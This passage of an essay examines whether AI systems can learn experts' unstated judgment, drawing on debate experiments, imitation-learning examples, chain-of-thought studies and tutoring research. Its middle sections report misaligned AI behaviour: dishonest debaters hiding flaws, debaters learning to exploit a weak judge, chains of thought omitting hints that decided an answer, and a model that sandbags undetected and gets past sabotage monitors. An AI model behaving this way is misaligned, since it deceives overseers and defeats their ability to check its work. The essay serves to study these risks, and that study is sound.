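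Christiano mainly defends against the fourth premise, by distinguishing between losing information and losing generality. A team that can no longer translate has lost facts about French that were stored in someone's brain. He is willing to give these up and work with what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common queries. He cares more about whether copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable with access to books, databases and human experts. If so, they could relearn French from outside sources, as they could any other information about the world.

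He judges the random function in the same way, by what it encodes:

- If its values are meaningless, losing them costs nothing.
- If they encode what he values, he thinks the loss is tolerable for a time. A system could still avoid obvious disasters, stay under human control, and learn the details of his values later.
- If they encode how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, the loss may be serious, because systems that have the information may outcompete those that don't.

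Expert judgment often belongs in the third group. A doctor's sense that a patient looks ill is useful because it predicts something.

Dai replied that relearning a skill might require abilities that are harder to train than the skill itself. For example, copies would have to apply linguistics to rebuild translation from reference works. When he wrote, machine-learning systems could already translate, but as far as he knew they couldn't apply linguistics. Christiano accepted that this was a restriction on the whole method. Language models can now discuss grammar fluently, so the example is dated, but the general objection still holds.

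Dai also doubted that copies could safely relearn a skill from outside experts. Showing an expert large pieces of a task risks exposing her to the same manipulation the scheme was supposed to prevent, but if the pieces are small, she can't use her skill either.

Correcting mistakes is difficult too. When a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary training slightly adjusts all the connections in a neural network. A team of copies instead has to work out which of its many small judgments went wrong, and there may be no single error to find. For example, the team might pick the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence after two large groups of copies have assessed how plausible each meaning is.

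The random function proves that splitting a task can destroy a skill completely, but it doesn't show how often real skills are lost this way. Christiano's distinction is sound, and it means that losing a skill wouldn't doom amplification. Still, a team that could eventually relearn medicine might be a poor substitute for a doctor, and only experiments can show how much worse it would be.

### Judging film reviews in pieces

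In an early experiment with people, the nonprofit research organization Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four judges assessed each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

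| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate, so judging in pieces helped somewhat. But Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping most acceptances correct. With two other pass marks, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought says it can't tell from the results whether the last two rows really differ.

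One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, shows how splitting a task can lose context. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. A whole review might run to 5,000 characters, and several remarks elsewhere in this one made the meaning clear, but no 200-character quotation could convey it.

With another pass mark, 12 true claims failed, and in six of them the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review described how a woman called Ruth puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver belching smoke into traffic, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive. We would expect this partial loss if the parts of an input carry some of its information but not all.

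Showing judges the whole paragraph would probably have solved that problem. Ought expected larger arguments to help, though a similar problem could arise with a book whose tone emerges over several chapters. The experiment also can't be used to measure how much splitting reduced accuracy, because the only people who read entire reviews were the experts who supplied the correct answers, and there was no group of ordinary judges who did the same. Some of the failures also had causes other than splitting, since mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12.

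### Arguments too long to check

In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. In some versions, the debaters break an argument into smaller claims and pursue only one disputed claim at each stage, so the judge has to check only a small part of a very long argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested this with human debaters on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater could locate.

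A dishonest debater can hide a flaw by splitting an argument into many small steps, as an example with RSA-2048 illustrates. This number is 617 digits long, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each claim into smaller ranges, and almost every step that the judge checks will be correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 steps at random finds the flaw only 2% of the time.

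Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest ones could also be long, with around 30 claims before the debaters had expanded even half of the argument, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have ruined the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano note that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson could check at every step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in her experience, without being able to derive it from anything simpler. When she has to argue without it, her argument becomes long and fragile, and an honest argument may then look just like a dishonest one.

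Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick a smaller claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

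Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can only pick one at random, and it will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next stage, the error falls to 0.01. Since the prover's reward depends on the size of the error, it gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compete with the prover on average without much more computing power, provided that each claim splits into only a few smaller ones.

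The estimator can attack a *true* argument in the same way, by saying that some unspecified step is probably wrong. An honest prover is therefore sure of winning only if the argument is stable. Write $z_i$ for the correct answer to the $i$th smaller claim and $z'_i$ for a possibly mistaken one. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr[z'_i \ne z_i] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

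If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favorable studies must be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If a conclusion needs ten steps that must all be true, the chance of an error somewhere can be up to ten times the chance of an error in any one step, so $\rho = 10$. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

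If the theorem is right, a dishonest prover can no longer win by hiding a flaw that neither side can find. An honest prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose, which is safer than accepting a false argument but leaves the prover's knowledge unused. The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim and that a human can judge the final one. A radiologist who forms an impression in half a second may have no smaller claims to offer, so the method would protect people from bad arguments but would not recover her judgment.

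Recent trials show that people can learn from debates short enough to read in full. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about unfamiliar topics in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser, which might argue for either answer, did not improve it.

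The results were mixed when AI models were the judges. In tests where researchers had not given the models false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters for amplification because it relies on models taking over more of the overseer's work as training goes on. Carro and colleagues also cite another 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

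None of this tests what happens to a skill when people see only pieces. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so judges could read the entire exchange in a few minutes. Carro and colleagues mention earlier experiments that come closer to testing it, because the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges there did better with a debate than with a single adviser, but that comparison doesn't show how well they would have done if they had read the text themselves.

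## What an imitator of written reasoning misses

Splitting a task can destroy a skill because nobody sees the whole case. An imitator of written reasoning may receive the whole case and still fail to learn the skill, because the experts it learns from didn't write down the cue that decided their judgment. How much it misses depends on what happened to that cue.

Write $s$ for the situation, $r$ for the written reasoning and $d$ for the decision. We can model the expert as producing the reasoning from the situation, and then the decision from both:

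$$p(r, d \mid s) = p(r \mid s)\,p(d \mid s, r).$$

If the written reasons $r$ contained everything that mattered, we could drop the situation $s$ from the last term, and anyone who read the reasons could predict the decision $d$ without seeing the situation. The reasons leave out whatever influence $s$ still has on $d$ once we know $r$. The conditional mutual information $I(d; s \mid r)$ measures this influence, and it is zero if the reasons are complete.

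The imitator never receives $s$ itself. It receives a record of the situation, $x$, such as a written report or a set of measurements. It can then fail in three ways:

- The cue never reached the data, so $x$ doesn't contain it.
- The cue is in $x$, but the expert's stated reasons don't mention it.
- The imitator has learned both the stated reasons and the unstated step, but the case is new, and no written step lets anyone check whether the unstated one still applies.

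### A hundred fires with identical notes

Suppose a commander attends 100 house fires and writes the same note for each, "kitchen fire at rear, applied water, no effect." In ten of the houses the fire is really in the basement. He feels the heat and pulls his crew out of those, but stays in the other 90. An imitator trained on his notes and orders can learn that he withdraws from 10% of such fires, but it can't learn which ones are dangerous, because the notes are identical. If it matches his rate, it withdraws from about one of the ten dangerous fires and needlessly from about nine of the other 90.

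| | Withdraws from dangerous fires | Withdraws from other fires | Agrees with the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% |
| Imitator that matches his rate | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 82% |
| Imitator that always gives his commonest order | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Rule of always withdrawing | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

Agreement with the expert is a poor measure of safety here. The imitator that never withdraws a crew agrees with him more often than the one that withdraws crews as often as he does, but it leaves the crew in place every time the floor is burning.

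More reports of the same kind would not help. The uncertainty that remains about his order after reading the notes is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per fire},$$

and it is the same after a million fires as after a hundred. Someone standing in the room has no such uncertainty, so $I(d; s \mid r)$ is also 0.47 bits.

A more candid commander might add "did not feel right" to his notes on the ten dangerous fires. His reasons would then predict his orders perfectly, and $I(d; s \mid r)$ would fall to zero, but the imitator would do no better. It would write "did not feel right" about roughly ten fires chosen at random, then withdraw from those. A reviewer would see a plausible reason followed by the order it supports. Complete reasons therefore help an imitator only if it can produce them from the information it receives.

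Real notes usually vary, and some detail in them may partly stand in for the missing cue. Suppose the notes show that 40 of the houses have basements, including all ten of the dangerous ones. An imitator that withdraws as often as the commander would then withdraw from a quarter of those 40 houses, including two or three of the dangerous ones instead of one.

The department could also make it a rule to withdraw from every fire with these notes, which is worthwhile if staying in a dangerous house is more than nine times as bad as leaving a safe one. But judging whether the rule is worthwhile requires knowing how the fires ended and how bad each mistake is, and training an imitator to match the commander's orders doesn't provide either.

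The emergency doctors Alur and colleagues studied seem to have had information of this sort, because they could often tell which of two patients with identical records was in danger. An imitator with only those records couldn't have told the patients apart.

A chess program has a simpler version of the same problem. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that receives the current position but not the moves that led to it. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network can't tell from a position how often it has occurred. It could therefore draw a winning game by repeating positions. The researchers added a separate check that treats any move completing a third repetition as a draw, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into such a draw.

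### Learning the unstated step from decisions

Now suppose every firefighter's helmet carries a thermometer and a microphone. The commander's reports are as brief as before, but the sensors record the heat and the quiet. An imitator can compare the readings with the commander's orders and learn to withdraw from rooms that are hot and quiet, although no report mentions either. The strongest objection to worrying about what experts leave unsaid is that a machine can learn from what they do. Goldberg fitted his formulas only to psychologists' judgments, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists.

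The chess network is much more impressive evidence. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to make its estimates, but the network had to predict them from the position alone, with no search and no explanation of why one move was better than another. The largest network achieved a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Very few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it hadn't simply memorized the answers.

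Language models that reason in words had not come close to this. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that its authors knew of none that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language. A network seems to acquire a strong chess player's judgment more easily from scored moves than from commentary.

Human experts provide far less to learn from than Stockfish, the chess program that trained the network. Stockfish scored every option, including the bad ones, while a commander's order reveals only what he chose. When the researchers trained a small network to copy just Stockfish's best move, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a small network that learned from all the scores. Most of that gap seems to come from having fewer examples, because it largely disappeared when the researchers trained both networks on the same amount of data. But most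 professions lack examples. Klein's first study of fire commanders yielded 156 decision points, and even with 10,000 games, the larger chess networks began to overfit, meaning that they fitted their training data and did worse on new positions.

Where there are enough decisions, the objection is right about accuracy, but accepting it means losing the inspection that made written steps attractive. Hu and Clune could halt their agent before it did something forbidden because the agent stated what it was about to do. Suppose the microphone on one helmet fails and records silence. The imitator might order a crew out of every warm room and report that the water wasn't working. A reviewer reading the report would look for a problem with the water, not the microphone.

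Inspection is still possible by other means. An engineer could replay the case with the noise turned up and see whether the order changes. Researchers can also look inside the network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) analyzes another network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Researchers can also fit a model that people can read. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) notes that analysts often have experts' final decisions but not their rationale, and warns that a direct map from situations to actions may not reflect what the expert was trying to achieve. These methods can find a cue that the experts never mentioned, but they take more skill and time than reading a report, which anyone in the department can do.

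### When writing out the reasons makes the answer worse

Even if a network can learn a step that nobody stated, evidence from language models suggests that asking it to write the step down can make its answers worse.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that answered directly with models that first wrote a chain of thought. It used six tasks on which talking or deliberating makes people less accurate, including recognizing a face after describing it.

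In one task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. People who study examples can learn to recognize new strings that follow the rules without being able to say what the rules are. The models received 15 examples and had to judge whether a new string followed the rules or had one letter wrong. In another task, they had to match the person in one photograph to one of five other photographs, all of people who fitted the same description. The table shows some of the results, including two tasks on which a chain of thought helped.

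| Task | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings from hidden rules | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Matching faces | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Spotting a contradiction | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Choosing between similar apartments | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 50% |

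Guessing would be right half the time on the strings and a fifth of the time on the faces. GPT-4o scored 94.0% on a smaller set of strings when it answered directly, while o1-preview, a model that always reasons first, scored 57.7% on the strings. That gap is wider than GPT-4o's own fall of 23 points, but the fall is better evidence because it doesn't compare different models.

A third task shows how a chain of thought can go wrong. The models had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature matched the category for eight of the ten, and the license plates identified every vehicle. Answering directly, GPT-4o got all ten right after an average of 2.9 passes through the list. With a chain of thought, it averaged 12.5 passes out of a maximum of 15 and typically stayed at eight out of ten. The chain of thought seems to have led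 it to rely on the simple rule that covered most of the vehicles and neglect the exceptions. When the researchers told the models to match license plates, the chain of thought did no harm. The models had gone wrong by writing down a different method, even though the right one was easy to put into words.

Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because thinking makes people worse at them, so the results don't measure how often a chain of thought harms a model in general. On three of the six tasks, its effects were mixed. It made little difference when models judged how far a cup of water could tilt before spilling, perhaps because models have no physical experience of cups that words could interfere with. It usually helped on the apartment task, since a model can reread dozens of features that a person would forget.

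The effect of written reasoning varies among newer models too. On tasks about the letters in a word or string, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B could do better without its reasoning mode, while Gemma4-31B did about as well with or without it. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored over 99% on two of the tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped models work out what someone meant in a social situation, but on questions about everyday physics it sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can infer what other people believe, and found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Harder questions might cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of them.

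None of this proves that the models have tacit knowledge that is spoiled by putting it into words. A long chain of reasoning can fail just because errors accumulate. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 50 steps is free of mistakes only 36% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses an explanation of this kind and proposes another based on the limits of a model's attention. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy that rises with the length of reasoning, then falls. Accumulating errors could explain that pattern without any tacit knowledge. They explain the vehicle task less well, because the model settled on one particular wrong rule.

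### Whether the chain names what decided the answer

A chain of thought might also misreport where an answer came from without affecting the answer's accuracy. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The design closely resembles Norman Maier's experiment with the two cords.

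A hint is an artificial influence, and a model might omit it for reasons that don't apply to ordinary evidence. Still, the result fits a wider pattern. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that the reasoning a model writes is often not the reasoning that produced its answer. *To Think or Not To Think* describes a related shortcut, in which models choose one of the given options first and then work backwards to justify it, producing text that looks like a deduction.

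OpenAI's latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with it on September 3. Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

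These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide something. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is more reassuring about long plans, where a model that needs to write out many steps leaves more to read, than about the judgments experts make by recognition, which may need no written steps.

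OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo notes that some OpenAI researchers had coauthored a 2025 paper in which they described this method as valuable but "fragile". Still, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing, an earlier OpenAI study with 13 evaluations found that monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions.

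Future models may write down less of what they compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can pass information through the same layers several times before producing a word. The safety experts in the article were alarmed mainly that other companies might take the technique further, until their models' reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, called for an industry standard on keeping chains of thought readable.

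### Filling in thoughts that nobody wrote down

Better records of human thinking, such as recordings of people thinking aloud, might reduce the gap at its source.

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recordings of people thinking aloud help predict their choices. The data came from 72 people who had talked through 19 choices between gambles. A language model read some of each person's choices and wrote small programs that might explain them, and the researchers kept the program that best predicted ten choices the model hadn't seen. They then repeated the process with transcripts of the person talking. On average, the transcripts led to programs that predicted the unseen choices better, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.001$).

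The improvement appeared for only 59.7% of the participants, but using their words changed which type of program was best for 69.4%. Many people who had seemed to compare two options directly now seemed to work out an overall value for each one first. When two quite different accounts predict nearly the same choices, what people say can help decide between them.

The gambles made this easy in two ways. Everything relevant was written down as amounts of money and probabilities, much as the homes in Morris and colleagues' study came with a list of attributes. Each person also made so few choices that almost any extra information could help. We don't know whether a transcript would add as much to a record of 10,000 decisions by a radiologist.

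Think-aloud recordings are also scarce, so several groups have had language models write the missing thoughts. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web pages and insert the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. They then trained a small, less capable model with 1.1 billion parameters on the expanded text and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

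| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| A much larger supply of fresh pages | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

The small model could also improve by writing its own thoughts, after a start with some of GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage $X$ it wrote four candidate thoughts $Z$, and the researchers selected one at random with weights

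$$w = \frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

The numerator favors thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage more predictable, and the denominator penalizes thoughts the model would write about the passage anyway. Training on the selected thoughts produced a model that wrote better thoughts, and the gains continued for at least three rounds.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also add model-written thoughts to existing documents. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that such thoughts also helped a model predict ordinary text, a benefit Ruan and colleagues had not observed. The paper raises the concern that a model may simply be learning from the more capable model that wrote the thoughts.

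Ruan and colleagues call their inferred thoughts a proxy for human ones, and they tested whether the thoughts were useful, not whether the people who wrote the pages had ever had them. The difference hardly matters in mathematics, because a competent reader can reconstruct a step missing from a proof, and any valid reconstruction will do. A fire report is different, because the inferred thoughts can contain only what is in the report and what the model has already learned about fires. GPT-4o-mini might insert "the living room was unusually hot". That would be correct for the ten dangerous fires, but the reports on the other 90 would justify the same insertion equally well.

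Invented thoughts may also be too neat. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares a language model's continuations of students' remarks with what the students actually said while solving problems, and describes the model's versions as overly coherent, verbose and confident. An imitator that learned from them would learn the kind of tidy reasoning found in textbooks.

When the relevant cues are in the data, decisions can serve as a check on invented reasons. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, used experts that give no reasons at all, mostly programs that play poker extremely well. They showed a language model a situation and a rough description of what the expert did, and had it write eight explanations. They kept an explanation $z$ only if reading it made the model more likely to arrive at the expert's action $y$ from the situation $x$:

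$$\Delta(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x) > 0.$$

If the model would have chosen the expert's action 20% of the time, an explanation passes if it raises this to 50% but fails if it leaves it at 20%, however eloquent it is. The researchers then trained the model on at most two of the best explanations for each situation. In a version of poker with about a billion possible situations, the trained model beat the strongest rival method, and it kept this advantage in situations it hadn't trained on. The advantage disappeared when the researchers chose explanations at random, so it came from using the check to select them.

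The check removes explanations that are merely plausible, as the stocking and photograph experiments suggest we should. But it can't show that the expert acted for the reason that survives, and a poker program has no reasons in words to recover. An explanation might also pass because it gives away the answer. Yang and colleagues limit this by describing the expert's action only roughly ("mostly fold with occasional calls"), but their score leaves out a term that would penalize explanations the model would have been unlikely to write without knowing the answer.

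### A new case with no written step to check

An imitator may have learned everything its experts did, stated or not, and still meet a case they never faced. Suppose the imitator with the helmet readings has learned to withdraw from hot, quiet rooms, and its crew enters a recording studio. The walls absorb sound, so even an ordinary fire there is quiet. The imitator orders everyone out of a building they could have saved. If it had written "the room is quiet, so something must be muffling the fire", anyone on the crew could have pointed out that the walls were absorbing the sound.

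A human commander's intuition may also fail in an unfamiliar building, but someone can ask him about it. Questioning a machine helps less if it makes up an answer when asked. The danger is greatest when the new case looks ordinary, because nobody will think to ask.

The chess network's results hint at how performance can change in unfamiliar conditions. It was rated 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also note that people tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups are hard to compare, so the size of the gap does not measure how badly the network's judgment transfers.

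Research is a harder test, since a good project is supposed to be new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one result received a 2 and the other a 1.

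The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. They went wrong when they interpreted the results. One considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

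The agents also had AI systems review their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The written reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both the reviewers and the agents seem to have lacked a sense of which fault ought to stop the project. Experienced researchers may well have that sense without being able to state it.

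The study doesn't isolate poor judgment as the cause of the agents' failures. The coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment, or stuck to early conclusions. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about page limits and how long to spend exploring, and following those instructions requires no tacit skill. The task required them to produce a paper, so they couldn't give up. A software fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

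One failure does seem to come from learning from people. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared itself done seven hours early after another bad review. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human data but work at a very different speed. Human researchers could not have left examples of when to stop revising a paper that an agent can revise hundreds of times in an afternoon.

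More written reasoning did help. In earlier trials with the model's reasoning turned off, the agents skimmed the literature and produced papers too poor to send to the graders. To test whether the agents still lacked judgment, researchers could give them and experienced scientists the same half-finished projects, with the same results and list of criticisms, and ask only which projects to abandon.

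## Ways to pass on a judgment that nobody can state

A scientist who knows which project to abandon but can't say why can still pass on something useful. Other people can study her past decisions, record what she does while deciding, or show her two projects and ask which is better. They can also ask her to score the parts she can describe before she gives her overall impression.

| Method | What the expert supplies | What others can inspect |
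|---|---|---|
| Inferring rules from conduct | Past decisions | Written rules, which may not be the ones the expert uses |
| Reading traces of attention or concern | Ordinary behavior at work | Where the expert looked or what she recorded, but not why |
| Comparing results | A choice between two results | The choices, but not how a machine generalizes from them |
| Scoring by written criteria | A list of criteria and their weights | Every criterion and every mark |
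| Structure first, intuition last | Separate scores, then an overall one | The separate scores, but not all the reasons for the overall one |

### Rules that a language model infers from experts' replies

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had GPT-4o work out how expert math teachers respond to children's mistakes, using real tutoring conversations with first- to fifth-grade students. In one, a novice tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has 4 and eats 3. The child answered 10, and the tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. An expert, asked later what she would have said, suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

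Researchers used GPT-4o to list the decisions that experts make before they answer, based on 320 conversations that each included a novice's reply and an expert's. The version they later gave novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The main alternative was a framework that other researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis. It has three steps, each with a menu of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

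The researchers tested the guidance on GPT-4o itself and on 456 people who had never tutored math. GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes, and each person replied to five. GPT-4o then rated all the replies from 0 to 10. The first column of results averages its ratings for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The second shows how far the novices fell short of experts on usefulness and caring.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap |
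|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's guidance, written without the conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's guidance, written from the conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| The same, but limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with guidance written from the conversations than with the experts' framework, and that guidance narrowed the novices' gap by 0.517 points more than the framework did. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations did no better than the framework, so the model had learned something from the experts' replies. When GPT-4o had read only one to three conversations, its replies scored near or below the experts' own, and with larger samples they scored consistently higher before leveling off.

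These scores should be treated with caution because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and rated the replies. Its best replies outscored the experts' own by 0.675 points. It may have become a better tutor than the people it learned from, or it may rate highly a style that experts don't bother with. Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rated the same replies with the same main results. Two Claude models also repeated the whole first experiment with similar results, though each rated its own replies. These checks make simple favoritism less likely, but different language models may rate the same kinds of replies highly.

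Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 replies to check GPT-4o's ratings. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. The check covered too few replies to show which guidance human tutors would prefer, and nobody measured whether a child learned anything.

The clearest gains were also in warmth. Compared with the framework, the guidance from conversations raised GPT-4o's caring score by 0.448 points and its usefulness score by 0.170, though the gain in usefulness could be due to chance. Novices also improved a lot in caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. A general tip sheet from a college tutoring center, which doesn't mention math, did about as well overall as the guidance from conversations. It scored higher on caring but 0.404 points lower on usefulness, so the conversations seem to have taught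 GPT-4o something about teaching math.

The experiment by Cho and colleagues is good evidence that a model can recover what experts leave out or fail to emphasize, but weak evidence that it can recover what they are unable to say. Their claim that the results support Polanyi's view of tacit knowledge therefore seems too strong. Any tutor could say "praise the effort first", and the experts' framework does list encouragement as one option among many. The framework classifies decisions, so it is awkward to use as instructions. When GPT-4o had to fit what it had learned into three steps, novices did no better with them than with the framework.

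The guidance is easy to read and correct, but it leaves out much of the skill. One step is to "provide a corrective example", which doesn't explain why the expert thought of drawing cookies for this particular child. The method needs a capable model, since guidance from the older Claude 3 Haiku didn't improve replies. It can also find patterns only in what someone recorded.

### Detecting a nurse's worry from her notes

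An expert's behavior may show that she has noticed something she hasn't explained to anyone. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes changes that hospital nurses notice, such as blood pressure that recovers more slowly after they turn the patient, or a slight change in the patient's mental state. A worried nurse watches the patient more closely and records more. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that with paper charts she could also put a colored sheet at the front or circle a value in red. But colleagues rarely look at the comments she types into an electronic record.

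CONCERN is a program that looks for these patterns in nurses' records. Its developers trained it on 217,166 hospital stays to use one day's records to predict whether a patient would deteriorate during the next day. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon that the patient's doctors and nurses can see. The nurse doesn't have to explain her concern or even decide that she is concerned.

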